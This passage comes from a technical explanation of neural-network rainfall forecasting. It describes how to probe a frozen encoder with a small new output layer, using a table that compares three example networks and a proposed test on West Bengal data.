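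The remaining check looks inside the network. It is worth running even after a good result, because a well-ordered output can still give different kinds of day the same forecast. The check freezes the encoder, so its weights can't change, and trains a new output layer on its features to predict quantiles or the chance of heavy rain. The new layer should be small, ideally a single weighted sum for each output, because a large one could learn to predict the weather itself. The table shows what the checks would find for three networks in the flagged-days example.

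| Network | Output, flagged and other days | ROC area | Potential CRPS (mm) | Chance of rain from a new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, flag learned | 8 and 0.5 mm | 0.83 | 1.35 | 40% and 2.5% |
| Absolute error, flag learned | 0 and 0 mm | 0.50 | 1.80 | 40% and 2.5% |
| Squared error, dead layer | 2 and 2 mm | 0.50 | 1.80 | 10% and 10% |

With real data, the result needs two comparisons. The first is with the same small layer trained on an encoder with random weights. If that does equally well, the information was easy to read from the inputs and training the original encoder added little. The second is with a whole network retrained with the new loss. If the retrained network gives good warnings and the one with the frozen encoder does not, the original encoder never learned the information, lost it, or stores it in a form that a small layer can't read. A somewhat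 larger output layer can test that last possibility. If both networks do badly, the inputs probably contain too little information, although a poor design could produce the same result.

Imani and colleagues ran a similar check on CT images. They kept the frozen features of a network trained on squared error and replaced its output layer with a bin output. The new version predicted the average nearly as well as the original network. They scored only the average, so the result does not show whether the features also held information about rare outcomes.

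In West Bengal, the encoder changed along with the output, so this possibility remains untested. Testing it would mean adding a new layer with the same eleven quantiles to the saved squared-error network and training that layer on the network's original data. The Brier score at 64.5 mm would then show how much of the quantile network's 15% skill was already available from the first encoder.
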